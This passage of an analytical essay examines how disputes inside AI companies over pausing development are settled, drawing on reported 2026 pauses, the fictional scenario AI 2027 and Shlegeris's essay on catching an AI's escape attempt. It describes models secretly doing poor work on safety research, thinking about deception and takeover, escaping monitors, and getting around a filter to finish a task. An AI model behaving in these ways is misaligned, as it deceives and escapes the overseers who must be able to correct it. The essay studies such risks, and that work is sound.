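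The third explanation is the hardest to separate from bargaining, because a chief executive's opinion depends partly on what staff report and on whom the company most needs to keep. Altman and Amodei had both publicly called for a slowdown by late September 2026. Each may have reached that view alone, or after months of pressure from researchers. The clearest sign of bargaining would be those in charge accepting something they are known to oppose after a faction threatens to leave. Among these cases, that happened only in the 2023 crisis, when the directors, who had the formal authority, reinstated Altman shortly after dismissing him. Several of the people involved later testified under oath about how it happened.

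Bargaining between factions therefore best explains the 2023 crisis. It is also a good explanation of ordinary launch disputes, where product managers control the time and money that ethics staff need. A chief executive reacting to alarming evidence explains the 2026 pauses equally well and with fewer assumptions, though leaked messages about the restart dates could change that judgement.

### Disputes that never become public

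Disputes that reach the newspapers are a poor sample of all disputes. Suppose safety staff at one company ask for 100 delays and get 40. Ten of the 60 refusals lead to a resignation or a leak, but only one of the 40 successful requests becomes public. Outsiders see 11 disputes, ten of which the safety staff lost, and conclude that they lose 91 per cent of the time, when they actually lose 60 per cent.

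Some wins and losses leave no meeting, message or other record for a journalist to find, because one side gives in before a dispute starts. A product manager who expects the safety team to object may drop a feature before proposing it, which is a win for the safety team. The team can also lose this way, if a safety researcher who expects to be refused never asks for an extra week.

The direction of the bias also depends on the source. Most evidence about OpenAI in 2024 came from people who had left or spoke anonymously, and who had mostly lost their arguments. Much of the evidence about the 2026 pauses came from the companies, which have good reason to announce a pause but no reason to announce that they refused one. This change of source may therefore explain some of the safety side's apparent gains. It doesn't explain all of them, because the four-week halt to OpenAI's most advanced training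 is a real event with no known equivalent in 2024.

A company could settle much of this by letting an outside evaluator read a list of every request for a delay, with the reason, the length requested and the length granted. Even a few months of these records would be more informative than another dozen resignation letters, although they would leave out requests that people were afraid to make.

### A disputed pause on ambiguous evidence

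Suppose that in 2027 a company's safety staff find signs that its best model is secretly doing poor work on their research, though each sign could have an innocent explanation. Nobody outside the company knows, and a rival is two months behind. The safety staff ask the company to stop using the model internally until they understand what is happening.

The faction that wants to continue would probably win. The safety staff would have only 51–49 judgements to make their case, while research staff could say how many weeks they would lose. No customer, journalist or senator would be asking questions. The chief executive would also have a moral reason to refuse a pause, because someone who thinks the rival is less careful can see continuing as the safer choice. In the bargaining model's original example, a launch default produced a three-week pause. If weak evidence halved what the company stood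 to lose from an open break, and a close rival doubled what it lost with each week of delay, there would be no pause.

The safety staff would probably still get some concession, such as closer monitoring, a ban on the model's most sensitive uses or a few days of extra tests, but an indefinite halt would be unlikely.

Such evidence may also become more common. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that Astra compresses and conceals its written reasoning more than earlier models did, which makes it harder to audit. If staff can't read how a model reached a decision, they have to infer its aims from its behaviour, which can usually be interpreted in more than one way.

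Anthropic's November delay is the best evidence against this forecast, because the company went ahead with it even though rivals were close behind. One reader of StanislavKrym's post pointed out that Anthropic was making other sacrifices too, including the staff transfers. But Anthropic postponed a training run that had not begun, whereas the safety staff in this example would want to take a working model away from engineers who use it every day. OpenAI did that in September, but only after a model had plainly escaped.

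Four changes could reverse the forecast.

1. **A different default.** If the company had to stop using the model until someone explained the warning signs, ambiguity would help the safety staff, because the research staff would have to show that the model was safe. OpenAI's 30-minute rule works this way for security alarms. Nothing similar is known to exist for a slow build-up of suspicious results.

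2. **A chief executive who already wants to wait.** This seems to have been enough at Anthropic in November. It is also the easiest of the four to lose, since one person can change their mind or leave.

3. **Support from people the company cannot replace.** An evaluator with the right to publish could confirm the warning, or senior research staff could threaten to leave together. The research staff's support would matter more than the safety team's, because the pause would interrupt their own work and the company would find them harder to replace.

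4. **Rivals that have to stop too.** Steven Adler, the former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" in place of ad hoc decisions. If the rival also had to pause, each week would cost less, and the chief executive would lose the argument that only the less careful company would benefit.

A different default would probably help safety teams most, because it would still apply under a chief executive who wanted to continue, at least until that person changed the rule. A public incident would also help, but safety teams can't plan on one.

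### The vote in *AI 2027*

The scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) contains the best-known fictional version of this dispute, set at an imaginary American company, OpenBrain. By September 2027 the company's best model, Agent-4, does AI research better than any human. The previous model, Agent-3, finds that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 improves their performance on some safety tasks, as if Agent-4 had been using its intelligence to sabotage the tasks. Probes of Agent-4's internal activity also suggest that it thinks about deception and AI takeover when it has no reason to.

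Once the human researchers learn of this, the safety team asks to shelve Agent-4 and go back to Agent-3. OpenBrain's leaders are interested, but they carry on because the evidence is circumstantial and a Chinese rival is two months behind. In October a whistleblower gives the team's memo to The New York Times, and public anger leads the government to set up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders. The worried researchers brief the committee, and less worried colleagues answer that the evidence is inconclusive. The chief executive, feigning neutrality, suggests adding safety training and better monitoring while continuing at almost full speed.

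The story then has two endings, and humanity's future depends on how two of the committee's ten members vote. In one ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. In the other, it votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, and a few quick fixes make the warning signs disappear without solving the problem.

Up to the leak, the scenario matches the forecast above. The safety team has ambiguous evidence and no public incident, and it loses. The leak and the new committee then bring in outsiders and end the company's sole control over the final decision, as the bargaining model would predict. The slowdown is only partial at first. OpenBrain cuts off the shared memory that lets copies of Agent-4 coordinate, and shuts the model down only after outside researchers help catch it lying. The White House also considers replacing the chief executive but backs off after employees protest, which echoes the events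 of 2023.

This scenario draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and on experience at OpenAI, where Daniel Kokotajlo worked, but it is not evidence of how companies behave. According to its explanatory notes, the writers found the ending in which OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4 most plausible. They wrote the slowdown ending as the most likely way for humans to stay in control from the same starting point. Although the votes in the two endings match, the writers expected the company to continue.

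The 2026 pauses make that expectation look somewhat too gloomy. OpenAI took its most advanced models away from its own staff for four weeks without a government committee's involvement, and Anthropic delayed a model even though a rival was close behind. But neither company was facing Agent-4. OpenAI was responding to a definite escape rather than a pattern of odd results, and its staff did not yet depend on a model that outperformed all of them. The race between American companies is also tighter in reality than in the fictional scenario. A later scenario, AI Futures' *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), gives OpenBrain two rivals one month behind and departs from the ending in which the company shuts Agent-4 down.

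Kokotajlo's team has since recommended a plan that would not depend on a vote inside one company. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, as Rodriguez and Cox describe it, the United States and China agree to a verified ban on runaway improvement by AI systems, so that superintelligence arrives in 2040 after about a decade of cautious work. Such a deal would remove the argument that OpenBrain's leaders use to prevail in September 2027.

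### Would catching an escape attempt be enough?

Buck Shlegeris's August 2024 essay *Would Catching Your AIs Trying to Escape Convince AI Developers to Slow Down or Undeploy?* considers a case with much stronger evidence. Shlegeris, who heads Redwood Research, imagines a company whose models do nearly all of its research. After months of good work, one copy tries to hack the company's data centre, and the monitors catch it.

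Shlegeris would have found this very alarming, but he doubted it would persuade everyone else. Colleagues could call it one strange event among a vast number of ordinary ones, or suggest that the model was imitating stories about rogue AI. Stopping would also be enormously expensive for a company in a race.

The September escape at OpenAI is the closest real test of Shlegeris's view. Monitors caught the model within minutes, outsiders did not yet know, and the company could have fixed the filter and carried on. Instead, it paused its most advanced training for four weeks. Shlegeris was too pessimistic on the narrow question of whether a company would slow down at all, at least about OpenAI in 2026.

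His doubts are better supported by what happened once the pauses began. OpenAI kept selling its products throughout both. After the Hugging Face breach, it treated the problem largely as one of weak isolation and monitoring, and it released a more capable model less than two months later. In September it went further and abandoned the run, but it started training again after building stronger barriers.

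That response may well have been right for these models. OpenAI called the September escape less serious than the July one, and an agent that gets around a filter to finish a search task may have no wider plan. Shlegeris's imaginary company has a harder problem, because its model is working against it. Better barriers would not change the model's goals, and staff who wanted to keep using it could cite the repairs as a reason to continue.
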